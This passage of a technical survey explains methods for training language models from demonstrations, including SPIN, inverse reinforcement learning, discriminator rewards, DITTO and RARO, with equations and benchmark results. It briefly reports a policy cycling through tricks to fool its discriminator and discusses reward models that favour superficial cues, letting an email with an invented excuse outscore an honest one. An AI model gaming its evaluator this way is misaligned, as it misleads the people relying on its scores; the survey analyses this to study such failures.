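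2. Training treats the demonstrated answer $y$ as preferred to $y'$ and updates the model with a DPO-style loss, using $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

One of the paper's examples is a prompt about how most people in Southampton commute. According to the demonstration, current data isn't available, but buses have historically been the most popular option. The SFT model invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer included a disclaimer that it had no up-to-date statistics and described the options without figures.

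Chen and colleagues proved that a model which matches the demonstrator's distribution is a global minimum of the loss, so training stops there. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the expression inside $\sigma$ averages zero whatever the new model is. Because the loss curves upwards, any variation around zero can only increase the average loss, and leaving the model unchanged is best. If the model doesn't match the demonstrator, there is a value of $\beta$ for which leaving it unchanged is not optimal. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model could match the demonstrator exactly.

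It doesn't guarantee that training gets there. If each round finds the exact minimum, Chen and colleagues show that the next model satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. In the example about Australia's capital, the model starts by giving "Canberra" 20% of the time and the demonstrator gives it 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, one round is enough to reach 60%. With $\beta=2$, the model moves to 38%, then 49%, and gradually approaches 60%. With $\beta=0.5$, it overshoots to 89%, returns to 20% in the next round, and repeats this for ever. Real training takes many small steps and rarely reaches the exact minimum, so this is a caricature, but it shows why the strength of the penalty matters.

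### SPIN's results and later reruns

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. They used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 63.16. On MT-Bench, which grades answers in multi-turn conversations, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More epochs of SFT on the full data set added less than one point on the six benchmarks.

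SPIN also did well against preference-based training. Another team had trained the same SFT model with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. SPIN's benchmark average was similar to the DPO model's after one round and higher after two. Most of these benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so the result is weak evidence of which model people would rather talk to.

Chen and colleagues describe their data as human-annotated, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. The demonstrator was therefore a stronger language model than the one being trained, which left the trained model plenty of room to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits what SPIN can achieve.

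SPIN did less well in later reruns. Li and colleagues used the same starting model as Chen and colleagues and also took 50,000 UltraChat examples. SPIN raised their benchmark average by 0.84 points after one round and 1.54 after two, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 2.66 and 3.98. The starting scores also differed (59.48 for Li, 58.14 for Chen), so the two groups probably ran the benchmarks differently. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 comparison, SPIN improved a similar model in the first round but left it worse than the SFT model after the second.

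### How SPIN differs from SFT

If SPIN stops at the same place as SFT, its advantage must come from the route. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss in place of the logistic one, and answers freshly sampled from the model in training, SPIN's update is on average exactly the SFT update. The part that pushes down the model's own answers averages out to nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y'}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

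Put another way, raising the probability of the demonstrations already lowers that of everything else.

Actual SPIN differs from this in two ways. First, it keeps the same sampled answers for a whole round, so the cancellation is no longer exact once the model changes, and training lowers the probability of answers that the old model gave too often. Second, the logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the model separates well. When the gap inside $\sigma$ reaches 3, a pair has less than a tenth of the influence it had at the start of the round, so training concentrates on prompts where this gap is still small or negative. At the first step of a round, neither difference applies, and the average update is the SFT update multiplied by $\beta/2$.

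Chen and colleagues avoided the linear loss because it has no lower limit, and training could drive the scores of the model's own answers towards minus infinity. The exact equivalence therefore applies to a version that is impractical to train for long. It still shows that comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers doesn't in itself add information.

### An explicit and an implicit reward

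Li and colleagues developed two algorithms for their two-level problem. The explicit one trains a separate reward model, and they show that the problem then becomes a contest:

$$\max_{r}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tilde y$ is an answer from the current policy. Training the reward model widens the gap between demonstrations and the policy's answers, and training the policy narrows it, much as in GAIL. In their experiments, Li and colleagues alternated only once. They trained the reward model on all the data and then trained the policy, at about the cost of ordinary RLHF.

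They tested this algorithm with a reward model of 1 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. The demonstrations were the preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference dataset. The resulting policy scored higher than SFT models according to a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters. But they had also used that separate model, which was trained on human preferences, to select the 10,000 best demonstrations for training. Preference judgements therefore influenced both the data and the evaluation, even though the algorithm used only demonstrations.

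Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities the trained models gave to the preferred and rejected answers in held-out pairs. On average, the SFT model gave the rejected answers higher probability, while the models trained with their two algorithms gave the preferred answers higher probability. This is only a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because long answers tend to have lower total probability than short ones.

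The implicit algorithm keeps the reward inside the policy. It differs from SPIN only in how often the model writes new answers, so SPIN is a special case. It needs no more memory than SFT, but generating the answers takes additional time. Li and colleagues' benchmark averages for different schedules were:

| Training | New answers generated | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
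| Starting model | None | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 2 epochs | Once (SPIN, one round) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 epochs | 5 times | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 epochs | 8 times | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 epochs | Twice (SPIN, two rounds) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4 epochs | 10 times | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 epochs | 16 times | 37.57 | 60.25 |

Li and colleagues recommend generating new answers about five times per two epochs. With four epochs of training, the larger model scored 61.03 this way and 61.02 with SPIN. The smaller model gained less than half a point under any schedule, and ordinary SFT left it at 37.27. These figures have no error bars, so the differences between schedules may be noise. Li and colleagues also prove that their algorithms converge, but only to a point where the gradient is zero, and they say it isn't clear which policy that is.

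### Learning a reward without sampling

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward inside the policy without generating any answers. A language model computes a number $Q(s,a)$, called a logit, for every possible next token $a$ after the text so far, $s$. It then turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s), \qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$$

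Adding the same amount to every logit changes $V(s)$ but leaves the probabilities alone, so SFT doesn't determine $V$. Wulfmeier and colleagues interpret $V(s)$ as the value of the text so far, which gives each token an implied reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added. This is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a given policy, with $V$ as the unknown function of the state. The method adds a penalty to the SFT loss in proportion to the square of this reward on the demonstrations. The penalty ties the logits at one step to the value of what follows, whereas SFT scores each token separately.

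Wulfmeier and colleagues tried the method on tasks that included summarisation and mathematical word problems. Zeng and colleagues, in a tutorial Wulfmeier co-authored, report that the model performed strongly on its tasks and still gave varied answers. Variety is useful to a developer who samples twenty drafts and picks the best, since near-copies offer no real choice. Because the method works from a fixed set of demonstrations, on-policy training can't explain its advantage over SFT. A restriction on the reward is the more likely reason, as it was in Li and colleagues' example with three answers.

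### Fewer than ten demonstrations

Most of these methods use thousands of demonstrations from many sources. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked whether fewer than ten from one person could adapt a model to that person's writing. Their method, DITTO, begins with SFT on these demonstrations and then creates comparisons for DPO. It ranks the demonstrations above all the model's answers, current and earlier, and ranks answers from later stages of training above those from earlier stages. Brown and colleagues similarly assumed that later attempts were better when they ranked a game-playing program's recordings by when it had produced them.

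A few demonstrations can yield many comparisons this way. If someone provides seven emails and the model writes ten drafts for each prompt, pairing each email with its drafts already gives 70 comparisons. These give the model more training examples but no more evidence about the writer, because they all depend on the same seven emails.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, news articles and blog posts, and in a study with 16 people who supplied their own demonstrations. Across the benchmarks and the user study, its win rate averaged 19 percentage points higher than those of SFT, prompting with examples, and other self-play methods. In the user study, participants preferred DITTO's text in 72% of its comparisons with other methods, compared with 60% for SFT and 48% for a model that had the demonstrations in its prompt. The participants were well placed to judge whether a text sounded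 like them, but the sample was small.

Style is easier to learn from demonstrations than many other qualities, because almost every sentence a person writes is evidence of it. Honesty is harder to infer from seven emails. If the model drafts a stiff message that also invents a hospital stay, DITTO marks the whole draft as worse than the student's own email. That comparison doesn't show whether the problem was the tone or the lie, so a later draft with the right tone and the same lie could still score well.

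## Reward models trained on demonstrations and the model's own answers, 2024 to 2026

A separate reward model trained on demonstrations and a model's own answers has the same weakness as DITTO. It can do well in training by using any difference between the demonstrations and the answers, including differences unrelated to quality. Much of the work since 2024 has therefore been about which answers to use as the rejected examples.

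### Who wrote it, or how good it is

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, applied to whole answers the two KL divergences that Ghasemipour and colleagues had used to compare imitation methods. Minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, is again SFT. Minimising the divergence in the other direction means solving

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_E(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

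which needs the demonstrator's probability for answers that the learner wrote. Nobody knows that probability, but a discriminator can estimate the difference between the two logarithms. The best discriminator has the same form as GAIL's, $D^*=\pi_E/(\pi_E+\pi)$, so

$$r(x,y)=\log D^*-\log(1-D^*)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

In a neural network, this is the input to the final logistic function. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, increases with that input, so it would rank answers in the same order.

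The SFT loss changes slightly if the learner is trained to reach each partial answer as often as the demonstrations do, instead of to match whole answers. Token $k$ of an answer with $T$ tokens then has weight $(T-k)/T$, so the loss penalizes early mistakes more than late ones. Sun and van der Schaar suggest that this might reduce compounding error but did not test it.

Training a discriminator and a policy against each other is unstable and takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to train the discriminator once and use it to pick the best of many drafts. The obvious training data are the demonstrations as positive examples and the starting model's answers as negative ones. But the demonstrator is usually a person or a stronger model, whose writing habits differ from the learner's in many small ways, so the discriminator can recognise the author from a favourite verb or a way of formatting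 lists.

Even a perfect discriminator has this problem. Suppose the demonstrator writes honest emails 95% of the time and opens 90% of them with "I hope this email finds you well". The starting model is honest 80% of the time and uses the greeting in 10% of its emails. If the two features are independent, the log-ratios give the rewards in the second column of this table:

| Email | Demonstrator against starting model | Fine-tuned model learned mostly honesty | Fine-tuned model learned mostly the greeting |
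|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with greeting | 2.37 | 0.83 | 2.26 |
| Honest, no greeting | −2.03 | 0.02 | −2.14 |
| Invented excuse, with greeting | 0.81 | −0.22 | 1.91 |
| Invented excuse, no greeting | −3.58 | −1.03 | −2.48 |

An invented excuse with the greeting beats an honest email without it, because the greeting is much better evidence of who wrote the email.

Sun and van der Schaar's remedy is to fine-tune the starting model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the starting model's. The demonstrations themselves are not in the discriminator's training data. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so they share most of its tendencies. Preference labels have a similar advantage, since annotators usually compare two outputs from the same model.

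The remedy removes only the differences that fine-tuning failed to copy. In the third column of the table, the fine-tuned model is honest 92% of the time and uses the greeting in 20% of emails, and honesty outweighs the greeting. In the last column, the model is honest 85% of the time and has copied the greeting completely, so the original problem remains. A developer would have to check which case applies, because a greeting is easier to copy than honesty.

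When both sets of answers come from models whose probabilities the developer can compute, the best discriminator needs no training at all. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the same log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward. Picking drafts by this score pushes further in whatever direction fine-tuning moved the model. If fine-tuning raised "Canberra" from 20% to 60%, as in the example about Australia's capital, the better of two drafts is "Canberra" 84% of the time and the best of five 99% of the time. The demonstrator gave that answer only 60% of the time, so this method can outdo the demonstrator. It exaggerates a copied greeting in the same way.

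### Harmless and helpful answers

Sun and van der Schaar took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations. A content filter blocked many replies to the harmlessness prompts, leaving 25,600 demonstrations out of 42,500. They trained GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness.

In the harmlessness test, the fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote several drafts for each prompt, and each reward picked one. A public reward model then scored the picks. The last column gives the share of picks that beat the answer the fine-tuned model gives without random sampling.

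| Reward that picked the draft | 2 drafts | 10 drafts | 50 drafts | Win rate, 50 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the two models | 1.93 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuned against starting model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Human preference labels | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |
| Demonstrations against starting model | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations against fine-tuned model | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |

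The fine-tuned model averaged 1.79 without selecting among drafts. Selecting with either reward trained directly on demonstrations made the result worse, and more drafts meant more chances of picking a bad one. The discriminator that compared demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's answers did worst. Sun and van der Schaar had predicted this because fine-tuning had already removed much of the difference in quality between the two, leaving the discriminator to separate them by authorship.

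GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70 on this measure, lower than the fine-tuned GPT-2's answers. GPT-4 declined to answer some test prompts, which may have lowered its average. Regardless, the score is a narrow measure of answer quality, since it ranks GPT-2 above GPT-4.

GPT-4 also compared pairs of picked answers, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it in both orders of presentation. On harmlessness, answers picked by the discriminator that compared the two models won 42% of the time against those picked by the preference-trained reward model and lost 23%. On helpfulness, they won 32% and lost 38%. Answers picked by either reward usually beat the fine-tuned Gemma model's ordinary answers, with win rates of 93% and 94%. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that demonstrations can match preference labels.

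Two features of the comparison favoured the demonstration-based method. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own. The discriminator had also trained on answers from the fine-tuned model whose drafts it later ranked, while the preference labels compared answers by other models. Preference labels for the fine-tuned model's drafts might have produced a better reward model.

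Some of the success of demonstrations in these experiments may come from GPT-4 writing better answers than the models that produced the preference data. DPO worked better when trained to prefer GPT-4's demonstrations to the starting model's answers than when trained on the human preference labels. Supervised fine-tuning on the human-preferred answers brought almost no improvement.

### Alternating between reward and policy

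Sun and van der Schaar trained their discriminator once, partly because they lacked the computing power for repeated rounds. Zeng and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, alternate between training the reward model and training the policy. They use the two-level objective from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. Let $\theta$ now stand for the reward model's parameters. With $\beta=1$, the gradient of the objective's $\log Z_\theta$ term is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's own answers, so the gradient of the whole objective $L$ is

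$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y')\big]$$

Training raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers until the average of $\nabla r_\theta$ is the same for both. Maximum-entropy IRL matched averages in the same way, but used the features of routes instead of $\nabla r_\theta$.

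Zeng and colleagues also prove that a finite set of demonstrations gives a good estimate of the objective, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. The proof applies to a reward fixed in advance, but training fits the reward to these same demonstrations, so the result doesn't rule out overfitting.

The exact gradient needs the best policy for every new setting of the reward model, which would be far too expensive. The practical algorithm repeats three steps:

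1. Reinforcement learning trains the policy for a limited time on the current reward model, with a KL penalty.
2. The policy writes a new answer $y'$ to each prompt in the demonstrations.
3. The reward model trains on pairs in which the demonstration $y$ counts as preferred to $y'$.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry loss from RLHF:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big]$$

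### What the Bradley-Terry loss changes

Reducing this loss moves the reward model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y')-r_\theta(x,y)\big)\,\big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

The difference of gradients is the same as before, but each pair now has a weight that shrinks as the reward model separates the two answers' scores, as in SPIN. The weighting lets a developer train on one batch of answers for a whole epoch before updating the policy.

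The replacement also changes where training ends up. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that wrote the losing answers. The original objective has the fixed reference model in that place. In the first round the two are nearly the same, and "Sydney", "I don't know" and "Canberra" get the familiar −0.92, −0.41 and 1.10. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the exact gradient would leave those rewards alone, but a reward model refitted to the new answers would score all three equally. This is how GAIL's reward disappears. If the next policy started again from the fixed reference, as the formula in the paper has it, "Canberra" would drop from 60% back to 20%. Real training covers only a round or two and stops well before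 the policy matches the demonstrator, so it avoids this cycle.

The Bradley-Terry loss also changes the scale of the reward, producing rewards of the same size whatever $\beta$ is. Under the original objective, rewards are proportional to $\beta$, so the best policy still matches the demonstrator when $\beta$ is small. Zeng and colleagues' theory sets $\beta$ to 1, but their experiments use 0.05 for summaries and 0.1 for dialogue. At 0.05, the best policy for the first-round rewards would answer "Canberra" practically every time, compared with 60% of the time for the demonstrator. That is an improvement if the demonstrator's most characteristic answers are the best ones, but the smaller $\beta$ also makes any error in the reward model twenty times as influential as it would be at $\beta=1$.

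### Two rounds on summaries and dialogues

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts from 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion parameters that had gone through RLHF. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time when the small model was trained with SFT, and 33% of the time when it was trained with the alternating method. A perfect imitator would reach 50%, so the alternating method closed about a third of the gap left by SFT. Over successive rounds, the reward model also became better at predicting human preferences between summaries, although it had not been trained on those preferences.

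The second experiment used UltraChat and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT on it. In each round, the current policy wrote 32 answers per prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the one the reward model scored highest to the one it scored lowest. The results were:

| Model | Average of six benchmarks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.03 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 59.84 | 3.29 |
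| Zeng and colleagues, one round | 61.73 | 6.33 |
| Zeng and colleagues, two rounds | 62.76 | 6.60 |

Most of the gain on MT-Bench came in the first round. About three fifths of the total gain on the six benchmarks came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score there rose from 42.96 to 53.34. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.72 to 58.10. SPIN's average fell mainly because its score on grade-school mathematics dropped from 39.88 to 24.79.

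Zeng and colleagues then tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Random guessing would get 50%. For SPIN, they used the reward implicit in the policy.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, one round | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
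| SPIN, two rounds | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, one round | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues, two rounds | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

These reward models learned from demonstrations and the model's own answers, the same kind of pairs that performed badly in Sun and van der Schaar's test. Several differences might explain the better results. The Mistral reward model was far larger than GPT-2 and may have learned more than style. In the summary experiment, both models came from the same family, so their writing styles may have been more similar. Repeated rounds also help, because a policy that learns to imitate a superficial cue produces answers with that cue, and those answers become negative examples. A reward model can also score well just by recognising who wrote each answer, on any benchmark where stronger models wrote most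 of the better answers. Zeng and colleagues did not try Sun and van der Schaar's choice of examples, so their results don't show which of these explanations apply.

### The fall in safety

The safety score fell from 62.2 to 48.9, so the final reward model picked the safer answer about as often as random guessing would. Zeng and colleagues did not test what caused the drop.

The most likely cause is the data, because UltraChat consists of general dialogues in which the demonstrator normally gives a full and obliging answer. A reward model that learns to favour such answers may also favour them when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour, even though refusing is often better. If the Mistral model refused more often than the demonstrator, refusals would also have been more common among the answers the reward model was trained to score lower. Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness results fit this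 explanation, since their demonstrations covered harmful requests and the answers their better rewards favoured were less harmful. A developer could test this by adding demonstrations of refusals to UltraChat and training again.

Length could produce the same fall, because refusals are often short. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in reward models trained on image captions, with no safety data. On the safety and bias part of one benchmark, a reward model built on a network of 2 billion parameters scored 99.8%, and one built on 8 billion scored 18.7%. The smaller model tended to give higher scores to short answers and the larger one to long answers, which was enough to pass or fail the test without having learned anything about safety.

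The starting figure of 62.2 may also mean little. It came from a model that had not yet been trained as a reward model and scored 37.3 on ordinary chat, worse than guessing. Training may have failed to add real knowledge of safety rather than destroyed it. Over-optimisation over many rounds is a less likely cause of the drop, since 12 of the 13 points were lost in the first round.

### Ordinary web pages as examples

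Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model on web documents, without preference labels or written answers to prompts. They split each document into a beginning and an ending and trained the model to score the true ending above endings from other documents. The method assumes only that a text's real continuation is better than a mismatched one, which is weaker than assuming that the text is an example of a good answer. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical web text steadily improved scores on both versions of RewardBench, and starting models of different families and sizes improved.

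It is not obvious why this should teach a model anything about quality. If the mismatched endings are a random sample of all endings, the best reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

up to a constant for each beginning. It measures how much more likely an ending is after this beginning than in general. Li, Fan and colleagues show what this can miss. Suppose that 90% of texts on every topic are accurate and 10% contain an error. The share of accurate texts is then the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and an accurate ending gets the same reward as an inaccurate one on the same topic.

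This problem may not arise in mathematics. "So $x=3$" is the right ending for some equations and the wrong one for others, so how well it fits the beginning depends on whether it is correct. This would help explain why mathematical web text was useful, although it is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

### Changing one fact

Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of another image. It reached 99% accuracy on this task but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of answers about images. A model can tell a caption about horses from one about a kitchen without learning to judge whether a caption describes its image accurately.

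They also repeated the comparison that Sun and van der Schaar had warned against, using human captions as the positive examples and a model's captions of the same images as the negative ones. The reward model agreed with the benchmark's labels only 36% of the time, well below chance. It had learned to recognise human writing, which didn't help it choose among 16 captions that were all written by a model. Between 41% and 43% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 37% to 41% of random choices.

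One alternative is to make the losing caption by editing the winning one. A short program turns "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence", which changes only the fact and keeps the author, style and length the same. Other edits shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption, and a small share of the pairs still use a caption from another image. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

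In the earlier example, where 90% of captions are accurate, such edits do reveal quality. If an edit always makes an accurate caption inaccurate and an inaccurate one accurate, the original is the accurate one in 90% of pairs. The best reward then scores the accurate version higher by $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$. The demonstrations can contain errors, as long as they are right more often than their altered copies.

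Li, Fan and colleagues left the vision-language network unchanged and trained only a weighted sum of its internal activations, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version. They used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to read, so some preference labels did influence the design. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used for that choice, their largest version scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On two other benchmarks, it and GPT-4o scored about the same. On one of those, the unchanged network scored 64.6% when asked which answer was better, compared with 59.9% for the trained reward.

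With the 2-billion-parameter network left unchanged, a reward model trained on 15,000 pairs with altered captions was 57% to 58% accurate on five categories of the development benchmark, compared with 54% for one trained on 15,000 pairs labelled by an AI system. But training the whole network on the AI-labelled pairs raised accuracy to 61%. The altered captions were also more than twice as long as the AI-labelled text, so the two methods did not use the same amount of text.

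The choice of edits affected what the reward learned, even when the overall scores were similar. Two rewards trained on different subsets of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on those five categories. The second scored higher on hallucinations, meaning claims the image doesn't support (78.4% against 72.0%), but lower on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

The rewards trained on altered captions scored well on a benchmark and could rank an edited caption below its source. But when they were used to choose among 16 captions from a model, the chosen captions contained about as many invented objects as the model's ordinary output. Li, Fan and colleagues then made new pairs from the model's own correct and incorrect outputs, using automatic checks to decide which was which. After training on 3,462 such pairs, the captions chosen by the reward contained invented objects 5.1 percentage points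 less often than the model's default captions, but the reward's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The check used to measure invented objects had also supplied some of the training labels, so the gain doesn't show that the captions became more accurate in other ways.

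## Discriminators trained alongside reasoning models, 2025 to 2026

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train this skill with a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the successful attempts, including their reasoning. A verifier can check a piece of code or the answer to a multiplication problem, but not a poem or a grant proposal.

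Demonstrations might fill the gap, since many good poems and proposals exist, but they contain only the finished work. Poets seldom publish the thinking behind a poem, so SFT on finished poems teaches a model to start writing at once. Similarly, a model trained with SFT on pairs such as "4,827 × 3,916" and "18,902,532" practises stating the product without working it out.

In principle, SFT could allow for hidden reasoning. The probability that a reasoning model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

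$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over every text the model might write as its reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum or its gradient exactly. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by learning a reward for the answer alone, using the same two-level objective as *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Reinforcement learning then only has to sample some reasoning, score the answer it leads to, and adjust the probability of the whole text.

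Two other methods from 2025 train a discriminator alongside a language model, but on different data. GAD, by Ye and colleagues, trains a model to imitate a stronger one, and its discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Right in the Right Way* that GAD doesn't need the probabilities the stronger model gave to each token. R-AIRL, by Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. According to Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, R-AIRL corrupts some of that reasoning to make negative examples, which lets it score the steps as well as the answer.

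### Comparing two answers

Cai and colleagues first considered a discriminator that is given a question and one answer, reasons about them, and classifies the answer as the expert's or the policy's. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the answer is classified as the expert's and 0 otherwise. Training becomes unstable as the policy improves, because once its answers resemble the expert's, the discriminator does no better than chance. Two equally good answers may then get rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy is trained to favor the first as if it were better.

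Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), shows the discriminator the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The discriminator can pick one as the expert's or declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

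A discriminator that would pick correctly with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ for picking and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.55. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the best strategy would be to always declare a tie. Every answer would then get 0.6, and the random differences would disappear.

A single language model serves as both policy and discriminator, and each training batch mixes the two tasks. Half of the pairs the discriminator judges come from the current policy and half from a store of earlier answers. Without the store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to each one after the discriminator no longer detected it.

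Cai and colleagues removed these features one at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The full method solved 41.3% of test problems. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the stored answers, 35.9% without reasoning by the discriminator, and 36.9% when the discriminator saw only one answer. It was 38.6% without the tie option and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. The last two drops may be noise, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

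### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematical problems, and Cai and colleagues used only the final answers from it. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The puzzle results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other results are for a model with 7 billion.

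| Training | Countdown, % correct | DeepMath, % correct | Poetry, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning the model wrote for each answer | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | n/a |

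RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown and 60% on DeepMath. SFT and DPO made the model worse on DeepMath. The DPO runs treated the expert's answer as preferred to one of the model's own, much as SPIN does. Further rounds of DPO mostly lowered accuracy, which fell on Countdown from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three.

RARO's improvement over SFT depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the Countdown puzzles, fewer than SFT. With 2,048 it solved 54.4%, and when Cai and colleagues doubled that model's limit at test time, it solved 61.3%. In one published example, the task is to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. The model makes 19 failed attempts, several of them repeats, before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Its reasoning also wrongly describes a result of 50 as "too low". The discriminator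 receives only the final expression, so it cannot penalize such mistakes.

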